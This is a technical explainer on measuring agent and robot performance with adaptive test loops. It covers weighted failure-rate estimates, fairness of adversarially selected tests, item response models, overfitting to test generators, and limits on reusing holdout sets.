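Favouring the hard condition less heavily does better than random sampling. For these numbers, the best split puts about 156 tests on the hard condition, three times its natural share, and has a standard error of 0.50 points. To find that split, the tester needs a rough failure rate for each condition, which a small pilot batch can provide.

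Strong targeting helps when failures are rare and nearly all of them come from conditions the tester can identify. Suppose a robot fails only in one condition, which makes up 0.1% of use, and fails in 10% of the episodes there. Its overall failure rate is then one in 10,000 episodes. A thousand random tests would have a 90% chance of showing no failures. With 800 tests in the rare condition, the robot would fail about 80, and the weighted estimate of its overall failure rate would be 0.010%, with a standard error of 0.001 percentage points.

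This precision depends on the claim that the robot never fails in ordinary conditions. Even if the other 200 tests show no failures, the failure rate in those conditions could be as high as 1.5%, which is 150 times the estimated total. The tester needs another reason to rule that out, such as a physical argument that an accident is impossible there.

### The main demonstration: crashes on simulated roads

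Self-driving cars fit this description well, since crashes are rare and need another vehicle or obstacle close by. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun et al., *Nature*, 2023) trained the surrounding traffic to cause crashes, then used weighting to recover the crash rate in normal traffic.

The surrounding cars mostly drive as recorded human drivers do. At dangerous moments, a neural network decides how likely one of them is to make a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in. The weight of a whole test is the product of the ratios for its individual steps:

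*W* = ∏ₖ *P*(*u*ₖ | *s*ₖ) / *q*(*u*ₖ | *s*ₖ)

where *u*ₖ is what the surrounding cars do at step *k*, *s*ₖ is the traffic situation, *P* is the probability of that behaviour among human drivers, and *q* is its probability in the test. Such products can easily get out of hand, since a ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps multiplies to nearly 14,000. In this design, the ratio is exactly 1 whenever the cars drive naturally, and in the basic highway test more than 99% of steps were not critical.

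That test was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. The car crashed in 1 in 312 tests with hostile traffic, compared with 1 in 6.3 million with natural traffic, so the unweighted rate was about 20,000 times too high. After weighting, the crash rates agreed within the precision of the comparison. Estimating the rate to within 30% at 90% confidence would take 190 million tests with natural traffic, but took an average of 91,000 with hostile traffic.

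The comparison has limited precision because 234 million tests in natural traffic produced only about 37 crashes, a count that is uncertain by around 27%. The agreement therefore rules out a large bias, but a bias of 10% or 20% is still possible, particularly for individual types of crash.

A generator that finds more failures isn't necessarily better at measuring how often they occur. Feng and colleagues also trained a variant whose traffic learned from its own latest behaviour. This variant caused more and more crashes during training, but then underestimated the crash rate. It probably kept repeating the crashes it had learned to cause and hardly ever produced others, so the estimate left those out.

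The method also works with a real car driving among virtual traffic on two test tracks. After 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, the estimates were as precise as they would have been after more than 20 million tests in natural traffic.

Some of the same researchers have since used the method for a fuller assessment of the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe, reported in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The paper gives two results. The first is a pass or fail on each of 14 skills, such as turning left across traffic, with extra tests at high risk levels. A single collision fails a skill, and the system passed six. The collision percentages apply only to these tests and don't estimate how often the system would crash on ordinary roads. The second result is a weighted crash rate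 from about 3,500 laps of a simulated town. The rate was 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, around 1,000 times the human rate.

This separation is a good model for test loops because each number measures one thing. The team also checked *p* against real driving. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real figure of 3.00 for Michigan. The tests gave the system the true positions of other road users, so its crash rate doesn't include the effect of perception errors. A system that crashes about every 330 miles also doesn't really need accelerated testing, since random driving would have exposed it fairly soon. The method is more useful for cars that are nearly as safe as people.

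### Weighted scores for robots

For robots, *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to predict which situations are risky, and used its scores to choose both training data and some of the tests. The simulated four-legged robot fell or got stuck in only about 0.036% of runs, so roughly 120,000 uniformly drawn runs would have produced about 43 failures. The targeted runs produced at least 681, so a weighted estimate of the failure rate can draw on many more failures.

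They also ran 50 weighted trials with a real arm that puts a banana on a plate:

| Policy | Weighted failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.2% | 6.2% to 16.7% |
| Retrained on random scenes, used only in risky scenes | 8.5% | 4.6% to 13.1% |
| Retrained on risky scenes, used only in risky scenes | 3.7% | 1.3% to 6.6% |

He and colleagues report an *effective sample size* of 12.44 for these trials, calculated as (Σ*W*)² / Σ*W*² for weights *W*. It equals the number of trials when all weights are the same, and shrinks as a few trials carry more of the total weight. The first interval is narrower than 50 random trials would give at that failure rate (about 10 points wide instead of 17), although 12.44 alone would suggest that the trials are worse than random sampling. The effective sample size depends only on the weights, so it doesn't reflect where failures occur, which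 may be mostly where weights are low.

The intervals may still be too narrow. The team computed them by resampling the 50 trials, which can't produce a failure in a heavily weighted scene if none occurred there in the original trials. The weights also make the score represent a pool of 10,000 candidate scenes, which may not match the places where people would use the robot.

### Targeted tests and fair rankings

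Weighting recovers one agent's average, but it doesn't make tests chosen from one agent's failures fair for ranking several.

Suppose agents A and B each pass 70% of a large set of tasks, independently of each other. A loop that targets A keeps only the tasks that A failed. On this new test set, A scores 0% and B scores 70%, although they are equally good. If the loop had targeted B, the scores would be reversed. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) describes scoring models on items chosen using their own outputs as a form of circular analysis.

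The effect is weaker when agents fail on the same tasks. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied how much failures overlap, using 18 language models and four sets of reading and common-sense questions. One model at a time served as the *adversary*, which turned each question into a list of numbers. Many simple classifiers learned to answer the questions from those numbers, and an algorithm removed the questions that the classifiers usually got right.

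The remaining questions were harder for nearly every model. On one set, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. Guessing would score about 33%. The ranking also changed with the choice of adversary. Models built on the same pretrained network as the adversary typically dropped several places, and none rose. The evaluated models had been trained separately from the adversary, so sharing a pretrained network was enough to put them at a disadvantage. Robot policies built on the same vision-language model as the adversary may well have a similar disadvantage.

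Some of the reshuffling is probably noise. Phang and colleagues point out that when all scores lie between 35% and 45%, a few questions can move a model several places. They also found that filtering tended to keep questions on which human annotators disagreed. Similarly, a loop that keeps the tests an embodied agent fails will also collect tests with doubtful success predicates.

### Fresh runs and a group of agents

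The simplest remedy, as with the worst cases from a search, is to count only fresh runs, which removes the part of the bias that comes from luck. Suppose A always fails 20 of 100 tasks and has a 12.5% chance of failing each of the other 80, so it fails 30 on average. If the loop keeps those 30 and runs A again, A will pass about 29% of them, up from 0%. B still passes 70%, because the test set still contains A's 20 real weaknesses but not B's.

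Luck distorts the top of a ranking in the same way. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) notes that sorting models by score favours luck as well as ability, even on a clean test that each model takes once. If ten equally good agents each have a 70% chance of passing each of 100 tests, the winner will score about 77% on average.

The loop can remove the rest of the bias by selecting tests based on the results of a group of agents, preferably one that doesn't include the agents being ranked. CUA-SEE, the loop for desktop software, does this with three agents from different companies. The group has to be varied, because tests selected using three policies built on one vision-language model will be biased against every other policy built on that model. Phang and colleagues likewise suggest combining several different adversaries and evaluating a wide range of models, but note that combining adversaries takes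 more resources and wouldn't stop the filter from favouring disputed questions.

Keeping only the tasks that separate two agents exaggerates the gap between their scores. Suppose agent A passes 70% of tasks and agent B passes 60%, independently of each other. On the tasks that exactly one of them passed, A scores 61% and B 39%. The order is still right, but the gap has grown from 10 points to 22. Such a set can help testers decide which agent is better, but it can't tell them by how much.

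Even when test items are selected using a group of models, the selection can change the order of models with similar scores. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* reports an experiment by Zheng and Yang, who selected benchmark items using the answers of models from half of the developers and then scored models from the other half. The overall ranking hardly changed, but nearly tied models from different families swapped places more often than they did with comparable random sets of items.

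### Anchor sets and item response models

An anchor set, a group of tests repeated unchanged in every round, lets us compare agents that took different rounds. Suppose agent A passes 60% of the anchor tests and 50% of the new tests in round 1, and agent B passes 75% of the anchor tests and 50% of the new tests in round 5. B's odds of success on the anchors are 3 to 1, twice A's odds of 1.5 to 1. If B's odds would also be twice A's on round 5's new tests, A would have passed about a third of them.

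An *item response model* does this calculation for many agents and tests at once. In its simplest form, the Rasch model,

P(agent *a* passes test *t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θₐ − βₜ)))

where θₐ is the agent's ability and βₜ the test's difficulty. When the two are equal, the agent passes half the time. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results together, and agents that never took the same test become comparable through chains of agents and tests in between.

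The model adds little when every agent takes every test. *CWE-bench* (2026), a set of 250 computer-security tasks, gave each agent four attempts at each task. The fitted abilities ranked the agents in the same order as their plain success rates. The model did put agents and tasks on a common scale, which identified 66 tasks that even the strongest agent was unlikely to solve.

The model can also place agents that have taken different tests on one scale. Yang and colleagues used such a scale to date the saturation of robot benchmarks. Of its 44 policies, 25 ran on at least two benchmarks, and these policies link the benchmarks. To check the scale, the team hid all of a policy's results on one benchmark and predicted them from the remaining results. The predicted average was off by 6.8 points, compared with 11.9 when they assumed that the policy would do as well as the other policies had. The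 predictions put pairs of policies in the right order 71% to 85% of the time. This is accurate enough to place a policy roughly, but not to separate policies of similar ability.

The Rasch model assumes that the same tests are hard for every agent. A test loop breaks this assumption by choosing tests that are unusually hard for one agent. In Yang and colleagues' data, the three agents built on general-purpose language models scored 12 points higher than the scale predicted on open-ended tasks and 9 points lower on long ones. This is a small sample, but a loop that generated only long tasks would have underrated these agents. Yang and colleagues allow each policy a separate adjustment for each benchmark. A test loop could likewise include an adjustment for the target agent on tests written against it, and estimate the agent's general ability from the anchors.

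A fitted difficulty can also hide a bad test. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) warns that it may also reflect a task's feasibility, strictness and noise. An impossible task, for example, looks extremely hard. Solvability and scoring therefore have to be checked before the model is fitted.

Choosing the anchors takes some care:

- **Select them without looking at the target agent's failures.** Otherwise they carry the same bias as the rest of the round.
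- **Cover a range of difficulty.** If both agents pass every anchor, the anchors can't show which is better.
- **Use enough of them.** With 50 anchor tests, the 15-point gap between A and B has a standard error of about 9 points, so it could be chance. With 200, the standard error is under 5.
- **Keep every result.** Deleting the tasks that A passed is what took A from 70% to 0%, and the same deletion would distort a fitted model.

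### Comparing one round with the next

Scores change between rounds because the agent, the tests or the scoring changed. To separate these causes, the tester has to freeze each round as a *snapshot* that someone else could run again. The snapshot should contain the tests, object models, success predicates, simulator version and control interface, as well as the generator's settings and the probability of each test. Freezing only the test files is not enough for embodied agents because, as Lai and colleagues note, simulators also change over time.

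With snapshots, the tester can run the old agent on the new round. In this invented example, the mug robot's score had fallen from 90% to 45% because the tests moved toward its weaknesses, and a retrained version then took both rounds:

| | Round 1 tests | Round 2 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Old robot | 90% | 45% |
| Retrained robot | 92% | 70% |

The retrained robot scored 2 points higher than the old one in round 1 and 25 points higher in round 2. The round 2 gain overstates the improvement because its tests were aimed at the old robot. If round 1 resembles ordinary kitchens, the 2-point gain is the better measure of what a household would notice, though it takes several thousand episodes to distinguish such a gain from chance. Comparing the old robot's round 1 score (90%) with the retrained robot's round 2 score (70%) would wrongly suggest that the robot had got worse.

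Some tests turn out to be faulty after they have produced scores, like the LIBERO-PRO task whose instruction and predicate contradicted each other. When testers withdraw such a test, they have to recompute the scores of every agent that took it and reconsider any diagnosis that relied on it. They also have to recheck tests that the generator derived from the false failure, so each test should include a record of its parent. Testers should look for faults among the successes too, because people tend to inspect failures more closely, and if they remove only false failures, every correction will raise the score.

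Ren and Ahn give an example of how much scoring alone can affect results. To save money, they at first showed their automatic judges only the beginning and end of long answers, a median of about 6% of the text in the longest reports. When the judges read 20 of those reports in full, the average quality score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 and the share of reports without contradictions fell from 90% to 5%, although the agent had not changed. The team gave the scoring rules version numbers, recomputed the results and withdrew two earlier conclusions.

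To measure how often their comparison between versions raised false alarms, Ren and Ahn also split the users of one unchanged agent randomly into two halves, 4,000 times. A test that treated each user's requests as independent found at least one "significant" difference in 98% of the splits. Grouping requests by user and adjusting the thresholds reduced this to 4.5%. Robot tests have the same problem, because ten episodes in each of 20 kitchens are not 200 independent results. Repeatedly splitting the kitchens of one unchanged robot at random would show how often a comparison raises false alarms. Ren and Ahn then planted faults in the records to test how large a decline had to be for the comparison to detect it. It detected a 3.2-point rise in failed answers 80% of the time, but the rate at which users had to repeat a request had to rise by 18.1 points to be detected as often.

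### What to publish with a score

A reader can interpret a score from a test loop only by knowing how the tests came about. For the mug robot's 1,000 tests, a sufficient report could look like this, again with invented details:

```
Agent:        mug robot, version 3, frozen before the round
Tests:        round 4 snapshot, 1,000 kitchens, one episode each
Aimed at:     failures of version 2
Selection:    800 kitchens with the handle facing the wall, 200 facing out,
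              drawn at random within each group
Raw result:   32.4% failed (describes this round only)
In use:       3.9% failed, 95% interval 2.0% to 5.8%
Weights:      5% and 95%, from a survey of 400 homes; largest weight 4.75
Anchor set:   200 tests, version 2 passed 71%, version 3 passed 78%
Withdrawn:    12 tests with a faulty predicate, replaced before scoring
Excluded:     31 episodes with simulator faults, listed and rerun
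Files:        every test, its probability, its parent and each result
```

The interval accounts only for chance variation in the 1,000 tests. If a survey of 400 homes finds 20 handles facing the wall, the true share could plausibly be roughly 3% to 8%, and that uncertainty alone would put the failure rate anywhere from about 3.1% to 5.0%. A careful evaluator would report both sources of error.

Other people can use the individual results in the last line to apply their own weights, remove a test they distrust or place the agent on a common scale. Yang and colleagues could not include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in their fitted scale because only its average scores were public. Its reported score on RoboDojo was 65%, well above the 42% of their top-rated policy.

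## Detecting and preventing overfitting to the test generator

Most teams use the same test loop to improve an agent and to check whether it has improved. A rising score may therefore reflect *overfitting to the generator*, which is improvement on one generator's tests that doesn't carry over to tests from other sources.

Every test generator produces tests with recurring patterns. One that builds kitchens for the mug robot might use the same dozen mug models, leave the counter to the left of the mug clear and begin every instruction with "put away". If the robot comes to depend on these patterns, new tests from the same generator can't reveal the dependence, because they contain the same patterns.

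### Training, selection and common origin

The most direct way to overfit a robot to the test generator is to train it on the generator's tests. If a team trains a robot on the generated kitchens where it failed, then generates more, the robot may learn to grasp a mug by the rim when its fingers don't fit at the handle. It may also learn a sideways grasp that needs clear counter to the left of the mug. Both grasps work equally well in this generator's kitchens, but the sideways grasp works badly in many others.

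Selecting a robot by its test scores can overfit to the generator even without any training on the tests. Suppose the developers build 20 versions of the robot and keep the one with the highest loop score. Part of its lead is luck, which a fresh run removes. The rest may come from being suited to the kinds of tests the generator tends to produce, and a fresh run with the same generator won't remove that advantage.

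The generator and the agent can also use language models from the same family. The tests will then tend to describe kitchens arranged as the robot's model already predicts, with the mug beside the coffee machine rather than behind the toaster. This can give the agent an advantage in the first round, before anyone has trained or selected anything.

Being related to the model that builds a test can also put an agent at a disadvantage. When Phang and colleagues used one language model to filter questions, related models fell in the ranking. Such a filter keeps questions that related models tend to get wrong, whereas a model that writes tests from scratch draws on what it and related models have learned.

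### Measuring how much carries over

To detect overfitting, the tester runs the old and the new agent on two sets of tests. One set contains new tests from the generator, which neither training nor selection has used. The other comes from an independent source. In this invented example, the team also reruns the kitchens that it trained the robot on:

| Tests | Old robot | New robot | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
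| Kitchens used for training | 10% | 90% | 80 points |
| New kitchens from the same generator | 40% | 75% | 35 points |
| Kitchens from an independent source | 38% | 45% | 7 points |

The share of the gain that carries over is the gain on independent tests divided by the gain on the generator's new tests, here 7/35, or 20%. A team that saw only the second row would report five times the gain on independent tests.

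Noise can hide the smaller gain if there are too few independent tests. With 1,000 independent tests for each robot, the 95% interval for the 7-point gain runs from 2.7 to 11.3 points. With 200, it runs from −2.6 to 16.6, so the robot might not have improved.

A low share doesn't prove overfitting. Suppose the handle faces the wall in 80% of the generator's kitchens but in only 16% of the independent ones. If the new robot succeeds 44 points more often in all such kitchens, whatever their source, and performs as before in the rest, its score will rise by 35 points on the generator's tests and 7 points on the independent ones. These are the same numbers as in the table, but here the repair is completely general, and the gains differ only because fewer of the independent kitchens have a handle facing the wall.

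Faults in the independent tests can also make a gain look smaller than it is. If 40% of those tests are impossible, the highest possible score is 60%, and the robot has gained 7 of the 22 points it could have gained. The comparison would also be distorted if one of the two test sets used a stricter success predicate.

The tester can fix most of these problems by applying the same checks and scoring rules to the generator's tests and the independent ones, then comparing the gains within each condition. A gain of 44 points in the generator's wall-facing kitchens and 40 in independent wall-facing kitchens would mean that the repair works in general. If the gain in the independent kitchens were only 5 points, the robot would probably have learned something about the generator.

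### Evidence from agents that learn from failures

The clearest evidence that repairs can fail to carry over comes mostly from software agents. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied ten language models with fixed weights. After a failure, the agent wrote lessons for itself as notes, a skill document or changes to its supporting software. Three of the four environments involved websites or other software tools, and the fourth, ALFWorld, was a household described in text.

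The team gave each model tasks that it had already failed three times. The agents learned only from failed attempts, and nobody told them that the attempts had failed. At intervals, the team froze the lessons and tested the agents on a separate set of tasks.

Agents also retried each failed task right after learning from it. On four websites from the WebArena benchmark, they succeeded in 3.5% to 15.4% of these retries, depending on the model and site. Some of these successes may be luck, since an agent with a 10% chance of completing a task will fail four attempts in a row about two-thirds of the time.

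On the separate tasks, most agents finished no better than they had started. One small model's success rate on a forum site fell from 25.9% to 7.4%, but that is a drop from 7 to 2 of 27 tasks and could be chance. In a simulated shop, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score fell from 31.1% to 23.8%, while the score of Qwen3.5-27B, which stored lessons differently, rose from 21.6% to 32.2%. In the household, extending the learning to 800 tasks didn't produce lasting gains either.

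Wrong diagnoses were part of the problem. In one household episode, the agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It searched all ten drawers, saw the statue on the first shelf, walked on without it and ran out of steps. In the lesson it wrote, the agent praised its thorough search. Reviewers found that 25% to 53% of the updates they read, depending on the model and environment, gave the wrong cause.

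With only human-verified lessons, agents repaired slightly more of the failed tasks in all five set-ups tested. But in four of the five, their final scores on the separate tasks were still no better than with no lessons. The lessons were true but tied to the details of the original task.

This setting is harsher than that of most test loops, which record which episodes failed and usually have some successes to learn from. Zhao and colleagues found that learning from successful attempts helped more on new tasks than revealing the official results or letting the agent investigate its failures.

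*SEES* (2026) improves robot policies by training them on their failures. It splits a long chore into steps and finds the one where the robot most often fails. It then restores simulator states saved just before that step, has a language model write a check for whether the step succeeded, and trains the policy from those states with reinforcement learning. Related steps share one small set of trainable weights, called an adapter.

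The 16 hardest test chores, called Composite-Unseen, were not used for training or for choosing between versions. Success on them rose from 3.5% to 6.1% with one VLA and from 6.0% to 7.1% with another. Before any training, splitting the chores into steps had changed these rates to 4.7% and 4.2%, so training added 1.4 and 2.9 points. If each rate comes from 50 episodes per chore, the 1.4-point gain could be chance, but the 2.9-point gain probably isn't.

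On LIBERO, *SEES* raised average success from 53.1% to 65.4%. Each task had 50 starting states, of which 20 served for training, 15 for approving new versions (5 in each of three rounds) and 15 only for the final test. This split prevents the policy from scoring well by memorising starting states, but the better evidence comes from tasks that had no training of their own:

| LIBERO suite | Trained tasks | Untrained tasks | Number of untrained tasks |
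|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 59.2% → 82.9% | 82.2% → 93.3% | 3 |
| Spatial | 40.4% → 49.8% | 49.3% → 57.3% | 1 |
| Goal | 39.1% → 56.2% | 85.3% → 89.3% | 1 |
| Long | 58.2% → 63.0% | 88.0% → 89.3% | 1 |

The last column follows from the published averages, although according to the paper, three or four tasks per suite had no training. A single task with 75 trials is weak evidence, and the gain in the Long suite is one extra success.

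The Object suite gives more convincing evidence, with 25 extra successes in 225 trials. It also shows why the starting level matters when measuring transfer. Training removed 62% of the failures on the untrained tasks and 58% on the trained ones. The untrained tasks still gained fewer points, 11 compared with 24, because they had only 18 points left to gain.

In *RoboCoEvo* (Qi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the language model GPT-6 Astra groups a policy's failures by type. For each type, it writes one program that detects the failure and another that recovers from it. The policy then trains on the successful recoveries and its original demonstrations. After two rounds, the success rate rose from 79% to 93% on RoboTwin and from 79% to 91% on ten RoboCasa tasks. On six BEHAVIOR-1K chores, the average share of goal conditions met rose from 0.40 to 0.56.

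The team collected failures using different random seeds from those used in training and in the official test. The final scores therefore come from new scenes but the same tasks. These results belong in the second row of the mug example's table, and there are no results for the third row.

Qi and colleagues also checked whether other failures had replaced the targeted ones. On RoboTwin, the share of episodes that failed in one of the targeted ways fell from 18.8% to 6.0% after the first round, while other failures rose from 2.1% to 4.0%. Some episodes probably got past the original problem and failed at a later one. Total failures fell by about half, so counting only the targeted failures, which fell by about two thirds, would have overstated the improvement.

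The old detectors were also less accurate on the retrained policy. They had assigned at least 94% of the original policy's failures to the right type, but only 54% to 72% of the retrained policy's failures until GPT-6 Astra revised them.

The results depended heavily on how the repairs were made. On a trash-pickup chore, the original policy succeeded in 17 of 40 episodes. Retraining raised this to 23 when each type of failure had one shared recovery program, but lowered it to 8 when separate sessions of the language model worked out a recovery for each failure. Qi and colleagues suspect that the separate solutions were too inconsistent to learn from. Training on ordinary successful demonstrations gave 14, so successes away from the point of failure didn't help on this chore.

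Lessons can also carry over between tasks. In *EmbodiedEvo*, Li, Chi and colleagues (2026) let GPT-6 Astra practise controlling a simulated robot in one scene per task, writing code and notes as it went. They then froze these files and gave them to fresh copies of the model in new layouts. Average success rose from 8.5% to 30.2%.

For 12 of the tasks, Li and colleagues also tried files from other tasks. Files from the same task added 21.4 points, files from a related task 14.7, and files from a deliberately mismatched task 16.7. So around 70% to 80% of the benefit didn't depend on practising the same task. Much of it probably came from general knowledge of how to handle this robot, such as checking that the gripper still holds an object after lifting it. The result may not extend to another robot or simulator.

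The studies suggest that agents learn more from failures when they also find out what would have worked. The agents that learned least saw only failed attempts. *SEES* rewards a policy for getting past the failed step, *RoboCoEvo* supplies successful recoveries from it, and *EmbodiedEvo* lets a model keep trying in the same scene. But the studies differ in too many other ways to establish that this is the cause. Each study also draws its practice and test tasks from the same benchmark, so none measures how much of the learning would carry over to tasks from an independent source.

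### Why a holdout wears out

When several versions are compared on the holdout tests, the highest score is usually partly luck, so it tends to overstate that version's true success rate. If 20 versions each have a true success rate of 45% and their results on 200 holdout tests are independent, the best will score about 52% on average. This apparent gain is as large as the real gain in the mug example.

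Overfitting can get worse when earlier results shape later versions. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random label, so no method could predict the labels better than 50% of the time.

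A simulated analyst kept measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction in the training set and the holdout, then combined the best 500 into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on both sets but 50% on fresh data. Each correlation was tiny and accidental. The classifier scored well on the holdout only because the analyst had used the holdout to choose the measurements. A robotics team does something similar when it combines every small change that raised the holdout score.

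Dwork and colleagues propose a way to ration the information, called Thresholdout. For each question about an agent's performance, it does the following:

1. Compare the average on the training set with the average on the holdout.
2. If they differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds random noise, return the training average. The developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, return the holdout average with some noise, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
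4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

The method can answer a great many questions if few of them use up the budget. This is more likely in ordinary data analysis than in a test loop. An agent's scores on tests that target its weaknesses differ from its holdout scores from the start, so if those tests served as the training set, nearly every question would use up some of the budget.

The formal guarantee also requires too many tests to be practical for robots. With the constants in the proof, keeping 100 answers accurate to within 5 points at 95% confidence takes over five million holdout tests, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues still prevented overfitting in their own experiment with much looser settings.

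A simpler scheme, designed for public competitions, comes from Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*. It publishes a new score only if the new version beats the best previous one by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. In the version without settings to tune, the margin is

margin = *s* / √*n*

where *n* is the number of tests and *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions' results, test by test. Suppose the best version so far scored 38% on 200 tests, and a new version gets a different result on 40 of them. The margin is then about 3.2 points. If the new version scored 41%, its developers would still see 38%, but a score of 45% would appear.

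The worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions with exact scores, but only with a power of the logarithm of that number with the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the number of tests needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If ten teams share a holdout and each has its own Ladder, the holdout needs to be about ten times as large as for one team to give the same guarantee.

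Pass-or-fail answers reveal even less. After *k* such answers, a team's choices can have led to at most 2ᵏ − 1 different versions, because each answer splits its path in two. Dwork and colleagues use this kind of counting to limit the damage from reuse. Combined with a standard bound on sampling error, it gives the number of tests that keeps every one of those versions from scoring more than 10 points too high, with 95% confidence:

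*n* = ln((2ᵏ − 1) / 0.05) / (2 × 0.1²)

One look takes 150 tests, five looks take 322 and ten take 497. The tests must be random draws from the independent source, and the team must not learn anything else, such as which kitchens the robot failed in.

Reusing a holdout has often done less harm in practice than it could in theory. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a real competition to predict photo quality, and found little overfitting. They suggest that people already follow something like the Ladder when they use a holdout only to check whether their latest version clearly beats the previous one.

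The largest check of this kind concerns ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs that computer-vision researchers had used as a test for almost ten years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test of 10,000 photographs by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They split the difference between an old and a new score into three parts:

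difference = adaptation to the old test + difference in difficulty + chance

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new test, and chance could explain only about one point of that in a sample of that size. But the models stayed in almost the same order, and each extra point on the old test went with 1.1 extra points on the new one, or 1.7 on CIFAR-10, a smaller image test. If the drop had come from researchers adapting their models to the old photographs, the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than older ones. Recht and colleagues could also recover the original accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest new photographs. They therefore attributed the drop to the new photographs being slightly harder.

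The 1.1 measures how much of a gain carries over, and the equivalent figure in the mug example is 0.2. The retest is good evidence that selecting versions on a fixed, varied test can be fairly safe. It is much weaker evidence that training on a generator's output is safe, because ImageNet researchers didn't train on their test photographs.

The retest also supports comparing gains instead of scores. A careful copy of ImageNet can lower scores by 11 points, so the gap between 75% on the generator's tests and 45% on independent ones is weak evidence of overfitting by itself. The mug example is suspicious because the old robot scored about the same on both sets.

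### Safeguards and their costs

| Safeguard | What it can detect | What it costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate practice and scored scenes | Memorised scenes | More scenes | Habits shared by both sets of scenes |
| A second generator, built differently | Dependence on the first generator's habits | Building and checking another generator | Habits that both generators share |
| A sealed holdout | Overfitting by any route | Independent test authors, and failures that developers can't study | Conditions that its authors left out |
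| Records of which model wrote each test | An advantage from a common origin | Bookkeeping, and tests from several model families | Similar training data in different families |

Separating practice from scoring takes the least effort of these methods. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduces AA-Robotics-Sim, a benchmark in which language models control a simulated humanoid. For each of ten tasks, a model gets five practice episodes, each in a new scene. It keeps only the notes and code it wrote, then attempts ten scored scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and task details. Each scored run starts from a fresh copy of those files, so nothing learned in one scored scene helps in the next.

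The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes. It can't have done so by replaying a practised scene. But Artificial Analysis made both the practice and the scored scenes, so a model could still benefit from patterns common to all of them. In a test loop, the same arrangement would give the results for the second row of the mug table but not the third.

A second generator should differ from the first in as many respects as possible. If the first is a language model that invents kitchens, the second could be a script that samples objects and distances measured in real homes and uses object models from a different library. Ideally, it also runs in a different simulator. The developers should use it only for measurement, since an agent trained on its tests could overfit to that generator too.

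Tests from the second generator need the same checks for solvability and correct scoring as tests from the first. At EnactToM's cost per finished task, 1,000 tests would cost about $9,700 before any robot attempted them.

A sealed holdout works best when its authors have never seen the generator's tests. They might measure 200 real kitchens, rebuild them in the simulator and run the robot on a computer that the developers can't access. The developers then receive only a pass or a fail. They can't watch the failures, even though those are the ones they would most like to fix. If they did, they could tune the robot to those tests and would need a new holdout.

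Lai and colleagues say that the running costs of a benchmark include replacing hidden tests and tracking where each test came from. They also warn that hidden tests can leak through the models that help build a benchmark. A language model with the hidden tests in its working files could reproduce parts of them in the practice tasks it writes, so practice tasks should be written in a separate run without those files.

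Records of authorship make it possible to measure the effect of a common origin. The team needs tests by at least two model families and agents built on each, as in this invented example:

| | Tests written by family A | Tests written by family B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent built on family A | 70% | 58% |
| Agent built on family B | 60% | 62% |

A's agent scores 12 points lower on B's tests than on A's, while B's agent scores 2 points higher. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this, because harder tests would lower both agents' scores by a similar amount. The 14-point difference is the two agents' combined advantage on tests from their own family. With 200 tests in each cell, the margin of error would be about 13 points, so a serious comparison needs more tests. The record should also include which model wrote the success predicate and which one judged the test, because either could favour its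 own family.

Limiting looks at the holdout requires no setup but slows development. Under the bound above, a team with 497 suitable tests can take ten pass-or-fail looks, and might save them for candidate releases. Someone outside the team should log every look, because failed attempts count toward the ten even if the team reports only a success.

### When little carries over

If the gain on independent tests is small even within the same conditions, the team should look for the habit the agent has learned. As in the paired tests used to diagnose failures, the team can change one feature of the generator's tests at a time, such as the mug models or the clear counter, and see which change removes the gain. The next training round should then vary that feature.

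Training on related tasks together may also reduce overfitting. In a small comparison, *SEES* trained on three pick-and-place tasks and held out two others. Using a separate adapter for each trained task raised success on the trained tasks from 62.7% to 70.7% but lowered it on the held-out tasks from 75.0% to 72.0%. Using one shared adapter raised success to 74.0% on the trained tasks and 80.0% on the held-out tasks.

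The team shouldn't close the gap by training on the holdout's failures. That would raise the holdout score but leave the team with no independent measurement. If it needs the holdout kitchens for training, it should retire the whole set, publish the set's final result and have a new holdout ready before the next round.

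## What happens when tests and agents adapt to each other over many rounds

An agent can overfit to a test generator that never changes. Over many rounds of a test loop, the generator also adapts to the agent, and this *co-adaptation* can go wrong in other ways. The agent may lose abilities it once had, or the tests may stop revealing anything, while the score hardly changes.

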